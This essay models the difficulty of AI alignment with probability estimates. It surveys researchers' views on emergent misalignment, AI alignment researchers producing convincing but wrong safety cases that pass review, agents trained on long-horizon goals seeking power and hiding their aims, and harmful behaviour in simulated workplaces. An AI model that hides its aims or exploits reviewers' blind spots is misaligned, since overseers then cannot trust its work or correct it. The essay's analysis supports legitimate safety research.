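Suppose alignment has two essential parts whose difficulties are independent and log-uniform, up to 10,000 times the effort spent on each so far, and there is a 70% chance that the whole problem is solvable. Doubling the work on both parts then has a 0.4% chance of solving alignment, compared with 5.3% if it were a single problem with the same difficulty distribution. A hundredfold increase has an 18% chance, compared with 35%. If solving either part were enough, the next doubling would have about a 10% chance.

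Researchers have solved some parts of alignment quickly. In February 2025, a paper on "emergent misalignment" showed that training a model to misbehave on a narrow task could make it misbehave much more widely. According to *How hard a problem is alignment*, by June three papers had explained the effect and shown how to reverse it. This is encouraging for similar problems, but it doesn't show that the hardest part of alignment is as easy to solve.

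Alignment may also come in degrees. According to the same essay, it will probably resemble aviation or nuclear safety, where engineers add precautions until the remaining risk is acceptable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks political will and serious investment could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Greenblatt calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". If each doubling of effort removes a similar amount of risk, returns are still logarithmic, but each doubling makes AI safer instead of adding a small chance of a complete solution. Earlier work then has value even if alignment is never fully solved.

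The model is harder to apply if the amount of effort needed grows over time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that newer models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. Suppose effort grows by 21% a year and the amount needed grows by 10%. After five years, total effort has risen 2.6-fold, but only 1.6-fold relative to the amount needed, so the chance of success is 3.6% instead of the 7.2% it would be if the amount needed had stayed fixed. If the amount needed grew faster than effort, the field would fall further behind each year, however much it learned.

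### When nobody can recognise a solution

Alignment has no equivalent of Lean, which checked the AI systems' proofs in mathematics. A method may work on today's models, which people can still understand, and fail on more capable ones. It may also be good enough for future models even if no one can show that it is.

Failure so far is weaker evidence against low difficulties if researchers may have overlooked an adequate solution. Suppose alignment is certainly solvable, its difficulty is log-uniform between one researcher-year and 100 million, and people have done 10,000 researcher-years of work without recognizing a solution. If they would have overlooked an adequate solution half the time, there is a one-in-three chance that somebody has already found one. The chance that doubling the total work would reach the required amount is then 5%, down from 7.5% if no solution could be overlooked.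 This makes better evaluations more valuable, because they might show that an existing method works.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong case that the next system is safe, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. People train these systems partly to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. They may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

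Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a system is safe. Ten independent papers would raise the probability of safety from 50% to 99.9%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption and so amount to one piece of evidence, the probability rises only to 67%. Bowkis and colleagues note that agents share training data and internal parameters, and that research projects share methods, so such overlap is likely and may be hard to detect.

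Most fields correct such mistakes when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't depend on this, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. They also consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps assess the next. If each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, ten in a row would be right only 60% of the time.

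A funder can include false solutions in the calculation. Suppose a programme has a 35% chance of producing a real solution and otherwise produces a plausible false one. If reviewers accept 90% of real solutions and 20% of false ones, they have a 13% chance of accepting a false solution, and 29% of accepted solutions are false. Doubling total effort would raise the chance of a real solution to about 40% but reduce the chance of accepting a false one only to 12%. Halving the reviewers' error rate for false solutions would reduce that chance to 6.5%.

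Researchers have proposed several ways to improve checking. Leike points out that automated audits and other tests already measure progress in several areas, and that people should be able to understand the work of an AI system that does research at roughly human level. AI systems could also replicate important results many times. A reader of Leike's essay objected that copies of one model may repeat the same subtle mistake, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

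*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recommends training models to be misaligned in known ways, then testing whether researchers' methods can detect and correct the misalignment. Researchers can then check their results against a known answer, but only for faults they have thought to create. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar blind test of safety researchers, though its author thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

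### What the optimists and pessimists imply about difficulty

Leike is optimistic because simple methods have worked well. In 2025, Anthropic's alignment team used additional examples and training exercises to reduce the harmful behaviour that earlier models had shown in simulated workplaces. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of this behaviour in the team's tests was essentially zero. Leike doesn't claim that superintelligence will be easy to align. He thinks people need to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are and that they trust more than themselves, then let it work on the harder problem. The remaining human effort could then be modest even if the total effort, including AI labour, is enormous.

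Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned too, but that they provide little evidence about the hard part, because people can still read what these models do and see when it is wrong. Hubinger worried most about training AI systems to pursue goals in the world over long periods, which might reward them for acquiring power and hiding their aims. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%, and in late 2025 still thought researchers had barely encountered it. By contrast, Hubinger's estimate for catastrophic misalignment from pre-training alone, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had fallen from 5–10% to 1–5%.

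If Hubinger is right, recent successes are weak evidence about D, and most of the probability should stay spread over a wide range. Hubinger also gives two reasons for people to work on the hard problems now instead of leaving them to AI. People may need to solve some of these problems before they can build an AI that can be trusted to do the research, and a race between developers may leave too little time at the end.

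None of these researchers gave values for p and y, but the table shows what broadly similar views might imply.

| Illustrative view | Chance of being solvable within the limit | Limit, as a multiple of effort so far | Next doubling | Tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly more of the same work | 90% | 10 | 27% | 90% |
| Up to the size of Apollo | 70% | 350 | 8% | 28% |
| Possibly far harder, or impossible | 30% | 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 5% |

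The chance for the next doubling is 18 times as high in the most optimistic row as in the most pessimistic one. A funder who gave the three views equal weight would put that chance at about 12%, with three quarters of it coming from the optimistic view.

Some pessimists disagree about z as well as D. People who compare alignment with P versus NP often think alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough and most existing research won't contribute to one. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that mathematicians had put only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP, so a problem can be very hard even if it hasn't received an Apollo-sized effort. If only 100 of the 10,000 researcher-years spent on alignment were relevant, then with the same p and y/z, and no deadline, another relevant year would be worth a hundred times as much as if all 10,000 were relevant. A funder would still have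 to identify the relevant research, and the pessimists disagree about which research that is.
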